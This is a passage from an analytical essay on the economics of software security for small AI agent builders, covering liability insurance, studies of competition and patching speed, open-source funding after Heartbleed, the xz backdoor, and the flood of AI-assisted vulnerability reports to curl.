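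Such a rule drives out some firms worth keeping. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines a rule that lets people take part in a risky activity only if they own a certain amount. The best minimum in that model is always below the full harm they could cause, because a higher one shuts out too many people whose activity does more good than damage. The refund agent could also do more good than damage. If it saves 100 shops $200 a month each, it produces $240,000 a year in benefits. The expected harm from the leak is $40,000, even with no red-team test.

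The same model also supports the main argument against an exemption. In it, people with the fewest assets take the least care and are the most likely to start an activity that does more harm than good, because they would pay for so little of the harm. Exempting small firms would therefore remove the legal duty to test from the companies least deterred by the threat of damages, while a large company without that duty would still have millions to lose in court.

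Company size is also a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. The EU counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. This definition is not based on the number of users or the agent's permissions, so a two-person firm whose agent reads private mail for a million users can still count as small.

The effect of exempting small developers from a rule depends on the rule. Waiving a large fine for a company worth $50,000 barely weakens deterrence, because the company could not have paid most of it. Letting small developers file shorter forms does no harm if nobody needed the longer ones. But exempting them from basic checks, such as whether an agent's refund tool has an upper limit, removes protection that damages and fines cannot replace. A duty based on what an agent can do would suit small developers better than one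 based on headcount.

### When insurance would make a builder careful

Liability insurance could pay victims what the founders cannot, and it could give the founders a reason to test if insurers charged less for tested agents. But the founders have little reason to buy it. If there is a 2% chance each year of a $2 million loss, full coverage would cost at least $40,000 a year. Without insurance, the founders expect to lose $1,000 a year, which is 2% of the $50,000 they could lose. Almost all of the premium would cover losses that other people would otherwise bear.

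A law could require the founders to buy insurance. If the insurer could check whether they had run the $25,000 test, it could cut their premium from $40,000 to $10,000 for running it. The test would then save them $30,000 a year instead of $750, so they would run it. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way. Full cover would also mean the founders no longer had their own $50,000 at stake, so the test would save them nothing. This is why Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

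Checking how careful a company is costs a lot relative to the premium on a small policy. An insurer might spend as much on inspecting a two-person company as on inspecting one with 50 staff, so it has a reason to settle for a questionnaire. AIUC, which tests agents and insures certified companies, can better see what a builder has done. Its quarterly tests could also reveal a change in the base model that an annual form would miss. But the premium and the test together would cost $35,000 a year, more than half of the founders' $60,000 revenue, and they would have to pay much of it before the revenue arrived. Shavell therefore finds that the best level of compulsory cover may be less than the full harm.

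Connected tools make insurance harder to price. Kunreuther and Heal point out that an insurer will offer a smaller discount for protection if it suspects that the customer's partner is careless, because the customer may suffer the loss anyway. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and give each the full discount. But there are thousands of MCP servers, written by different people, many of them unpaid, and it is hard to see how one insurer could cover them all.

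Insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Trout writes that American car insurers together funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, something individual drivers could hardly have organised. Trout also reports cases of insurers underpricing risks to win market share, encouraging customers to comply only superficially, or helping them hide information. Competition between insurers can therefore undermine the checks meant to make builders careful.

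Trout expects insurers to reduce risk most for rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of damage to third parties, and proposes compulsory insurance for a few major AI developers. The founders' leak would also hurt third parties, but its $2 million of damage is far below that level. The argument for requiring small developers to buy insurance is therefore weaker, and depends mainly on their lack of assets.

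The new Product Liability Directive does not require anyone to carry insurance, though the European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030. An ordinary business policy may not cover the harm. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. If the founders' policy contained such a clause, their victims might have only the company's $50,000 to claim from, even if the founders had paid their premiums.

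## What software markets show about competition and security

Economists have studied whether software companies with more rivals take better care of security, and the two main studies disagree. Both measure how quickly a company patches a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. Researchers use patching because its dates are recorded, whereas companies rarely publish how long they tested a product before release.

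### Flaws that several companies share

Software vendors often build products from the same code, so one vulnerability can affect several vendors. The number affected varies from flaw to flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora and colleagues used this variation to examine whether vendors patch faster when others share the vulnerability. Their data cover many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003.

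When several companies' products share a security flaw, customers can compare how rivals respond and punish the slowest. Companies that don't compete can also put pressure on each other. Suppose an email program and a router contain the same faulty code. Once the router's maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it, work out the flaw and use it against the email program, so the email company has to hurry to patch its own product.

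Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) estimated in an earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average and that the threat of another company revealing the flaw brought them forward by about 24 days. If the two effects can be added together, almost a third of the total came from a threat that would exist without any competition for customers. The 2010 article also found evidence of both effects.

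The 2005 version also reports a result that matters for small builders, which is that a vendor with 10% higher sales of the affected product patched about 2.5 days sooner. If the same proportional relationship held over a wider range, a vendor with a tenth of another's sales would patch about 60 days later, a difference larger than the effect of competition. This is a large extrapolation, but the direction fits the argument that patching is a fixed cost, which a large seller recovers more easily.

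Vendors may also patch shared flaws quickly because they have less work to do. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, says one vendor writes the fix for a shared component and many others then build it into their products. The others save time but have to wait for the fix, and CERT/CC warns that each extra step makes a timely repair less likely. Neither the time saved nor the wait easily explains why rivals had a larger effect than other companies, unless rivals' products also share more code.

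### Browsers and the number of rivals

By contrast, Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found that web browser publishers patched faster when they had fewer rivals. Browsers are free, and most publishers earn money from their users' searches. They therefore compete for users on quality, which Jo's model treats as security alone.

In the model, n publishers divide a fixed number of users. A share B of all users are loyal and never switch, and bᵢ is the share loyal to publisher i. The remaining users divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to each one's security level, sᵢ. If S is the sum of all the security levels, publisher i's profit is

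profit = a × [bᵢ + (1 − B) × sᵢ/S] − φsᵢ²/2

Here a is the revenue per user. Because the model sets the number of users to 1, a is also the revenue of the whole market. The cost of security depends on φ and rises with the square of the security level, so each improvement costs more than the last.

A publisher raises its security until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

a(1 − B)(S − sᵢ)/S² = φsᵢ

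If every publisher chooses the same level s, then S = ns and the left side becomes a(1 − B)(n − 1)/(n²s). Solving for s gives

s* = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)

B is 0 throughout the table, and a/φ is 1 in the second and third columns. In the last column, the number of users instead grows in step with the number of publishers, starting from the same two-publisher market.

| Publishers (n) | Security of each browser | Share of market revenue that all publishers spend on security | Security of each browser if users grow with n |
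|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 47.5% | 0.69 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because it already has every user and none can leave. With two publishers, one that improves its security by 1% gains about 0.25% of all users. With twenty, it gains only about 0.05%, because it starts with a twentieth of the market. The improvement costs the same in both cases, so it is less profitable with twenty publishers.

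As the number of browser publishers grows, their total spending on security rises, yet each browser becomes less secure. The publishers all pay for much the same work, and each has fewer users to fund it. Small AI developers have the same problem with red-team tests, because the price is fixed and they have few users to cover it.

The last column separates the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of the number of users. If each publisher keeps the same average number of users, adding rivals raises security. The harm from competition in Jo's model therefore comes entirely from leaving each publisher with fewer users, which is a form of scarcity. No publisher in the model rushes its work to launch first.

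Loyal users weaken the incentive further. If 75% of users never switch, every publisher chooses half the security it otherwise would. Jo points out that people may stay loyal because they know little about security or the alternatives. In the formula, buyers who cannot see how well a builder tests its agent have the same effect as loyal users. A publisher whose users are mostly loyal also has little reason to improve, so the model predicts that a highly dominant publisher will invest less.

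#### What happened to patching times

Jo tested these predictions on 586 cases from 2007 to 2016. In each case, one of three research programmes reported a flaw to a browser publisher, which later patched it. Two of the programmes paid outsiders for the flaws they found, and Google ran the third. Publishers took 100 days on average to patch a flaw.

At any time during the period, between four and eight publishers each had more than 0.5% of the market. Patches arrived about five days sooner when there was one fewer publisher, after adjusting for the flaw's type and severity, the browser's age, the publisher and a steady trend over time. Going from eight publishers to four would therefore bring patches about 20 days sooner. Differences between publishers were at least as large, with Mozilla patching Firefox about 25 days faster than other publishers patched their browsers.

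Publication deadlines may matter more. When details of a flaw were published on the research programme's normal schedule, the patch came about 50 days sooner than when publication was delayed. Jo credits the pressure of disclosure, but the difference may be partly because the programmes could publish earlier when a patch came quickly.

Jo also concludes that a very dominant publisher patches more slowly and benefits less from having few rivals. The estimates behind this conclusion are statistically significant in only one of the two kinds of regression Jo used. They imply that, for a publisher with at least 40% of the market, dominance roughly doubles patching time in a market of four publishers but makes almost no difference in a market of seven.

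*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), the published version, covers 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same broad conclusion. Publishers can respond faster in a more concentrated market, but this advantage weakens when one publisher becomes too dominant.

The main weakness of the 2017 analysis is that all publishers faced the same number of competitors at any given time. Jo measured that number once a quarter, so the 586 cases contain at most 40 separate measurements. About three-quarters of the cases concern Internet Explorer, so the result depends heavily on how Microsoft's patching speed changed over ten years as other browsers gained or lost users. Jo allows for a steady trend, but a sudden change in Microsoft's staffing or patching policy could still look like an effect of competition.

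### Why both results can hold

Arora and colleagues count the companies affected by a particular flaw, whereas Jo counts the companies in a market. A browser publisher with seven rivals may be the only one with a particular flaw, which leaves customers with nothing to compare its response to. If its rivals share the flaw, anyone can see who fixes it first.

A company in a crowded market might therefore employ a small security team, as Jo's model predicts, and still rush to fix the few flaws it shares with rivals, because patching them later than a rival would make it look slow. This could delay other repairs. If a team of two drops its other work for three weeks to match a rival's patch, every other repair is delayed by three weeks.

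How companies earn money may matter too. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) describes the evidence as scant and mixed, and offers a theory in which competition affects paid and free products differently. The theory starts from the fact that attackers prefer products with many users. Customers who understand this are slightly wary of joining the larger product. A price cut therefore wins fewer customers, and prices stay high. Better security removes that wariness and makes price competition fiercer, so in this theory two firms that compete on price invest less in security than would be best for everyone.

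In one worked case of de Cornière and Taylor's model, the ideal is to fix 60% of flaws. Two firms that compete on price fix 40% if no customers understand the risk, and only 33% if all of them do. Better-informed customers make security worse in this case, which counts against the idea that buyers only need a way to check what a builder has tested. But the result can reverse if better security also attracts people who would otherwise buy nothing. That version fits the founders' market better, because many shops have yet to buy a refund agent.

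Firms that give their product away and earn money from ads cannot compete on price. In the model, they use security to attract informed users, so two competing firms invest more in it than a monopolist would. This doesn't reconcile the two studies of patching. Browsers are free, so the theory suggests that competition should improve their security, yet Jo found faster patching with fewer publishers. The comparison is loose, since the theory contrasts one firm with two and Jo's data contrast four with eight. Jo's own model also predicts that security improves when a monopolist gains its first rival.

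Adding firms can have an uneven effect on the security of paid products as well. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, a monopolist that serves the whole market invests the ideal amount in security, because it can charge customers for the losses it prevents. Adding a second firm makes security worse. A third weakens the incentive to underinvest, because each firm's security then has less influence on its rivals' prices. Even if a study correctly finds that competition harms security in a market of two firms, the result may therefore not apply to a market of twenty.

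### What patching time leaves out

A company can patch quickly and still sell unsafe software. Suppose one company tests carefully and leaves two flaws in its product, each of which takes 100 days to fix after someone reports it. Another tests little, leaves 20 flaws and fixes each in 20 days. The second company patches five times as fast, but its customers are exposed for 400 days instead of 200, adding up the days for each flaw. Fast patching may even be part of a strategy of releasing early, since in *Sell First, Fix Later* the firm that releases earlier with more bugs also invests more in patching.

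Careful testing also removes the easy flaws first, so the few that outsiders find later could take longer to repair. A study of patching times would then show slower repairs for the better-tested product.

Speed does matter when other people are likely to find the same flaw. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a study of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, found that 12.7% had more than one discoverer. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. A publisher that takes 95 days instead of 100, the difference Jo associates with losing one rival, is still too late for most of these repeat discoveries. These figures predate AI systems that can search code for flaws cheaply, so repeat discoveries are probably more common now.

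A patch protects users only after they install it. Dumitraș (2015) describes a flaw shared by Adobe's Reader and Flash. Users began to patch Flash three days after the flaw became public and Reader nine days after, but the Reader update took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Attackers often exploited the flaw that year, through both web content and PDF files. Someone who had updated only one program could still be attacked through the other.

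*The Attack of the Clones*, the research behind this account, followed ten applications on computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. Even the 52-day effect of competition looks modest compared with a wait of 152 days. Jo mentions a better-known example, the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals in England even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

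Another problem is that Jo's data contain only flaws that a publisher eventually fixed, so a company that abandons a product without fixing its flaws doesn't count as slow. Survival analysis, a statistical method that can include flaws not yet fixed, would handle this better. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues applied it to public vulnerability records in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*. But it can include only recorded flaws, and researchers have less reason to look for flaws in products with few users.

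### Breaches in competitive hospital markets

Counting actual failures avoids some of these difficulties. In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) studied about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011. They measured competition in about 380 local areas with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all percentage market shares. A market split equally among five hospitals scores 2,000 (5 × 20²) and one split equally among four scores 2,500 (4 × 25²), so a higher score means less competition.

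A 100-point increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration was associated with 5% fewer hospital data breaches. Gaynor and colleagues calculate that an area with four equal hospitals would have about 25% fewer breaches than an area with five. They suggest that hospitals facing competition move money from data protection, which patients can't see, to services that patients notice.

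However, much of the result may simply reflect the number of hospitals in each area. The main analysis counts breaches per area and adjusts for population and the number of beds, but not for the number of hospitals. If every hospital were equally careful, an area with four would still have 20% fewer breaches than an area with five. Gaynor and colleagues also analysed individual hospitals and report that the direction of their findings held in several alternative models. The 25% figure is still a poor guide to how much less carefully an individual hospital behaves under competition.

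Even if competition does make hospitals less careful about security, they differ from agent developers. A hospital can lose money on security for years without closing, and it rarely has to decide whether to open before testing its computers. The finding is more relevant to spending that customers cannot see than to the rush to release a first product.

### How far the results apply to small agent builders

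Small companies are largely missing from the browser data. More than a hundred browsers have come onto the market since 1990, but Jo counts only those with more than 0.5% of users as competitors. The flaws in the 2007 to 2016 sample are all in browsers from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which could all afford to pay for testing.

Companies that fail are harder still to find in such records. If the refund agent's founders released it after a weekend of testing, ran out of cash and closed before anyone reported a flaw, a study of patching times would not include them. Researchers would see only the companies that survived, which may have had more money or better luck. The evidence from established vendors therefore cannot rule out a lack of cash as the main reason for poor testing, since it barely covers companies that ran out of it.

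Competition to fix shared flaws would probably affect the founders less than it affected the vendors that Arora and colleagues studied. Small builders share many components, including base models and MCP servers. But the founders host their agent, so a shop never receives a dated patch. It would have to ask each builder when it fixed the problem and trust the answer. Builders of downloadable skills are easier to compare, because users can see when each one publishes an update.

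The threat of disclosure carries over better because it doesn't depend on customers noticing anything. When the developer of a popular MCP server publishes a fix, attackers can examine the change and look for agents that still use the old version. Large vendors have tried to reduce this risk with embargoes, which keep a flaw secret until everyone affected is ready to release a patch. In *vulnerability embargos are dead*, Jericho (2026) discusses a Linux kernel flaw called Dirty Frag and argues that kernel flaws affect too many vendors for a fully coordinated release. A two-person company is even less likely to be warned. Its founders would then learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers, however many competitors they had.

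Jo's model also applies only in part. With 20 builders in a fixed market and 90% of shops unable to judge security, the formula gives each agent a security level of 0.07, compared with 0.50 for two builders whose customers can all judge it. The shops' inability to judge security accounts for more of this difference than the number of builders does. If every shop could judge security, the level with 20 builders would rise to 0.22. Cutting the number of builders to two while 90% of shops still couldn't judge security would raise it only to 0.16.

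In the model, going from five builders to twenty cuts each one's security by about 45%. Keeping five builders but making security cost 3.4 times as much has the same effect. A builder with no security training could face costs that much higher than a specialist's just because it takes far longer to find and fix a fault. The model doesn't limit builders' cash, so it leaves out founders who would gain from better security but cannot pay for it.

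The assumption of a fixed market is the part of Jo's argument that fits refund agents least. Almost everyone who used the internet already had a browser, so a new browser publisher had to take users from the others. A new agent builder can instead sign up shops that have never used an agent. As long as there are enough of these shops, more builders will not necessarily mean fewer customers for each, so Jo's reason for expecting competition to harm security is much weaker. That reason would apply again if the market stopped growing and too many builders remained.

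## What open-source maintenance shows about scarcity

Open-source projects help fill the gap that studies of established software companies leave. Anyone may read, use and change an open-source program, usually for free. Many of the maintainers who review changes, fix flaws and publish releases are volunteers. When those volunteers have nothing to sell, competition for sales cannot explain poor security in their projects.

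The comparison is flawed because open-source projects still compete for users, contributors and attention, and some maintainers earn money from their project's reputation. One example is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of devices. In *ignore the slop*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), gives two reasons why the project cannot ignore vulnerability reports. Ignoring them would damage its reputation, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. In this case, the wish to keep users and customers leads to more care.

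Volunteers also pay for very little of the harm their mistakes cause. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, and the EU's new product liability rules exclude non-commercial projects. In the release-date model, builders who pay for a small share of the harm they cause test less even when they have plenty of money. Neglect in a volunteer project could therefore come from a lack of time or of liability.

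### Paid and unpaid maintainers

If a lack of money leads to poor security, paid maintainers should take more care than unpaid ones. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of businesses that use their software, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Most of these hobbyists would have liked to be paid, but 16% of all respondents did not want pay. Only 12% earned most or all of their income from maintenance.

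The first two columns of figures below come from Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. The last column comes from Grams's *Paid maintainers are significantly more likely to implement critical security practices* and counts both maintainers who already follow a practice and those who would consider it for pay.

| Practice | Paid maintainers | Unpaid maintainers | All who do it or would consider it if paid |
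|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) | 75% | 59% | 81% |
| Fixes and advice for vulnerabilities | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| A plan for receiving reports of flaws | 66% | 43% | 79% |
| Signed releases | 50% | 28% | 75% |

Tidelift found that paid maintainers were on average 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow the practices on its list. That figure is relative, and the absolute gaps range from 8 to 26 percentage points. Uncommon practices raise the average most. For example, 53% of paid maintainers had several people review each change, compared with 27% of unpaid ones, which makes the paid group almost twice as likely to do it. The paid group was only 12% more likely to use two-factor login.

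The difference in reviewing also shows why pay may not be the cause. Of the unpaid maintainers, 61% worked alone, compared with 26% of the paid ones, and someone who works alone cannot have two colleagues check a change, paid or not. Important projects attract both money and helpers, and the companies that rely on them may insist on better security. Grams accepts that the survey does not separate cause from effect.

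Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the result, since Tidelift (2024) promotes paying maintainers as a way for companies to reduce their risk. The list of practices drew partly on what Tidelift requires of the maintainers it pays, so some of the gap may come from the conditions attached to the pay and not from the pay alone.

The last column of the table probably overstates what pay would achieve. Three-quarters of maintainers sign their releases or would consider it for pay, but only half of those who already receive money sign them. Grams concludes that maintainers are willing to secure their projects, but not for free. This could describe people who have no time, or people who have free time but don't want to spend it on unpaid security work. Only the first group is short of resources in the way the refund agent's founders are.

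Two-factor login spread quickly among maintainers without any change in pay. The share using it rose from 54% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, after GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, made it nearly compulsory. The rise was about twice the gap between paid and unpaid maintainers. But two-factor login takes little work once it is set up. Outside audits take more, so requiring them might drive volunteers away. In the same survey, 60% of maintainers said they had quit or considered quitting.

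A newer survey by the Linux Foundation asked 234 contributors and maintainers about AI-generated code changes and the burden of reviewing them, but not about the effect of pay. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they receive are poor or AI-generated, compared with an average of about a quarter for all projects. People on the large projects also complained most about slow reviews, and the maintainers' main worry was burnout. Having more contributors evidently does not guarantee more people to check their work.

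### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Studying one project as its resources change avoids comparing important projects with obscure ones. OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that websites and phones use to protect data in transit. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

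At that time OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had no full-time developers. Nearly 1,500 problem reports were unanswered. Ericson of the OpenSSL Foundation writes in *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed* that the earlier team had fewer than ten regular contributors and "1 1/2 maintainers".

Within weeks, according to OpenForum Europe, 19 companies promised almost $4 million to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new Linux Foundation programme for software that the internet depends on. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, OpenSSL had grown from two main developers to 15 members.

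Walden measured the change with a regression discontinuity, a method that fits one straight line to the monthly figures before a cut-off date and another to those after it:

y = a + τD + b(t − c) + gD(t − c) + error

Here y is the outcome in month t, such as the number of code changes, and c is the cut-off month. D is 0 before the cut-off and 1 from then on. τ is the jump at the cut-off, and g is the change in slope.

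Before Heartbleed, developers made about 46 changes to the code a month. Afterwards, that number rose by an estimated 122, and the number of people contributing each month rose by about 14 from a base of seven. The code changed most from February 2015, when the team began a clean-up. The number of statements fell by 11% and a standard measure of complexity by 7%. The project also went from 42 tests in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the version current in 2019.

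| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 30 | 5.3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 7 | 4.2 |

Walden concludes that OpenSSL became much safer after the money arrived, even though the number of known flaws rose sharply at the same time, because most of the flaws were old and the developers had begun to look for them. Only five of the 91 found between 2014 and 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. That comparison makes the new code look somewhat better than it should, because the code had been public for less than three years and flaws can take years to find. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two. The lower severity of later flaws and the larger number of tests are better signs of improvement.

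The project's records also suggest that it had been short of people to do the work. Coverity, a code scanner, offers free scans to open-source projects, but somebody has to read the results and make the repairs. OpenSSL's developers mentioned fixing problems it had found until January 2009, and then not again until May 2014, a month after Heartbleed. Scanning might still have missed Heartbleed. Walden cites research on the difficulty such tools had with flaws of that kind.

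The method cannot separate the effect of the funding from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Heartbleed was world news, and hundreds of volunteers joined the project, although 331 of the 554 people who contributed afterwards made only one change. Google's free testing service found nine of the 16 flaws for which the project recorded a method of discovery. Google and the OpenBSD project each started a rival version of OpenSSL within months, so competition for users increased along with the funding. Walden chose February 2015 as one of the cut-offs partly because the graphs jumped there, so the analysis was almost certain to find a jump. However, the project's blog confirms that the clean-up started then.

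OpenSSL is a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the four salaries. But the project neglected security for years while earning almost nothing from its users, so a rush to win sales is unlikely to explain the neglect.

### The xz backdoor

Paying for tests would not have prevented the best-known open-source security failure of 2024, which involved xz Utils, a set of file-compression programs included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone and without pay. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases.

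The February 2024 release of xz contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its author run commands on certain Linux servers. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed in March that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. The new version had not yet reached most servers.

Jia Tan had disguised part of the malicious code as test data and put the code that activated it only in the release package, where people reading the public source would not see it. More tests would have helped little, because the attacker was one of the people who would have run them. The project needed a second trusted person with time to check Jia Tan's work.

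This shortage of people is hard to relieve safely. A tired maintainer needs help, and Jia Tan offered it for more than two years. Help Net Security reports that in Tidelift's survey, 66% of maintainers said the attack had made them less trusting of changes from outsiders, and 37% said it had made them trust their co-maintainers less. Vetting newcomers also takes time. According to Grams, only 13% of maintainers had a formal process for it, although 44% either had one or would consider it if they were paid.

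The founders of the refund agent take the same risk with each MCP server they borrow. An unpaid author who is tired of a small project may hand it to the first person who volunteers, and the founders would probably not notice.

### What later funding bought

Since Heartbleed, large technology companies have paid for several programmes to improve open-source security. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, launched in November 2024, pays maintainers to take part in a three-week programme of training, mentoring and work on their own project's security. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the first three sessions provided $1.38 million to 138 projects, or $10,000 each. Those projects published 191 new CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys.

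The first two sessions covered 71 projects. Their maintainers fixed more than 1,100 flaws detected by CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025). The grants came to less than $650 per flaw, not counting GitHub's staff and tools. A scanner's findings range from serious holes to trivial ones, so this low cost per flaw is hard to compare with the price of a $25,000 red-team test.

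These totals cover only funded projects, with no comparison group of similar unfunded ones. Maintainers who sign up for three weeks of security work presumably care about security already and might have fixed some of the flaws anyway. The OpenSSL record also makes the 191 new CVEs hard to interpret, since a project can publish more CVEs because its code is worse or because its maintainers have started looking for flaws.

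Cochran reports in *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* that a fourth session paid more than $500,000 to 50 projects. One was OpenClaw, an AI agent that began as a weekend project.

GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* argues that funding works best when it is tied to specific security outcomes. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the founders would spend an unconditional grant on something other than a red-team test. But GitHub's totals include no group that received money without conditions, so they cannot confirm GitHub's claim. If more projects apply than the fund can accept, a lottery would at least provide an unfunded comparison group.

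Alpha-Omega, which Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft fund, makes larger grants to fewer organisations. It gave out nearly $6 million in 2024 and helped staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It also paid for audits and for work on the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) calls the combination of its grants and the recipients' energy "a formula that worked".

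The evidence for this is mostly a list of activities. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) records that the Apache Software Foundation was testing a safer release system internally and that Node.js had fixed critical vulnerabilities. Such work may well prevent attacks, but nobody can count the attacks it prevents, and the reported figures include no unfunded organisations for comparison.

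Both programmes concentrate on widely used software, which is a sensible use of limited money because one repair to a popular library protects millions of people. The author of an MCP server with 100 users is therefore unlikely to receive funding.

### A flood of AI-generated reports

Security work for open-source projects rose sharply in 2025 and 2026 because AI made it easy to search their code for flaws. The curl project kept unusually good records of what followed. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that its seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025.

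Many of the early AI-written vulnerability reports were worthless. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes one in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened and the debugging session was invented. curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 to discourage such reports, and by spring they had almost stopped. Removing the reward may have helped, but AI models were also getting better at finding real faults.

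Accurate reports then arrived in far greater numbers. Stenberg says curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI and most of them correct. In one week of October 2026, about ten arrived every day, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). That is roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier.

A correct report takes longer to handle than an invented one, because somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and fix it. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, says each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, ten reports a day would take 20 to 80 hours, full-time work for at least two or three people.

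Most of these reports describe real faults that matter little. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, explains what the maintainers made of them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security effect | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a suggested patch that would have created the flaw | 1 |

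Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something to fix, and eleven of those problems were still unfixed about two weeks later. Many concerned situations that no user had run into. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, which partly explains the low figure.

The most useful reports came from people who did the checking that would otherwise have fallen on maintainers. Aisle, a security company, used AI tools on curl for about a year, with skilled staff checking the results. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had found, and with dozens of changes to the code. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar effort by GitHub and Microsoft on six projects, in which the companies reduced thousands of raw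 AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately.

Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security that shows how large this cost can be. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing each finding for half an hour cost $128,000 in labour, so each one cost 9 cents to produce and $36 to check. If a scan of the refund agent's code produced 100 findings, one of the founders would spend 50 hours reading them before fixing anything.

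curl's maintainers responded by lowering some of their own precautions. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help to assess and repair them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that attackers get a slightly longer opportunity to exploit these flaws, and describes the key maintainers as strained and overloaded.

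The curl case comes closer than the surveys to showing the effect of scarcity alone. Within a year, curl's workload multiplied and its maintainers accepted a risk they had previously avoided, while nothing suggests that its rivals had changed. But curl is only one project, and the risk is small because serious flaws stay private.

More money would help only if a project could find people who know its code well enough to judge the reports. Stenberg lists 28 projects with too many reports, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, which both have many paid developers. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security (OpenSSF, 2026). Several of these donors sell the models that people use to write AI-generated reports, and one aim of the funding, according to the Linux Foundation, is to help projects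 handle those reports.

### Whether many eyes find every bug

OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed has anything changed* notes that Heartbleed, a bug that was two years old when it became public, cast doubt on the idea that public code is safer because anyone can inspect it. Supporters of open source often make this argument, which the writer Eric Raymond put as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If they were right, a small builder could publish its code and let others do much of the security review for free.

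The saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" assumes that people read the code. Suppose each competent reader has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. With 500 independent readers, the chance that at least one notices it is 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), but with ten it is about 10%. Users don't help find flaws this way unless they look at the source, so a widely used project can still have few readers. More than a billion devices relied on OpenSSL when it had fewer than ten regular contributors. Even the people closest to a project may not read much of its code. In the Linux Foundation's *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security* (2024), only 39% of maintainers and core contributors said they reviewed source code by hand.

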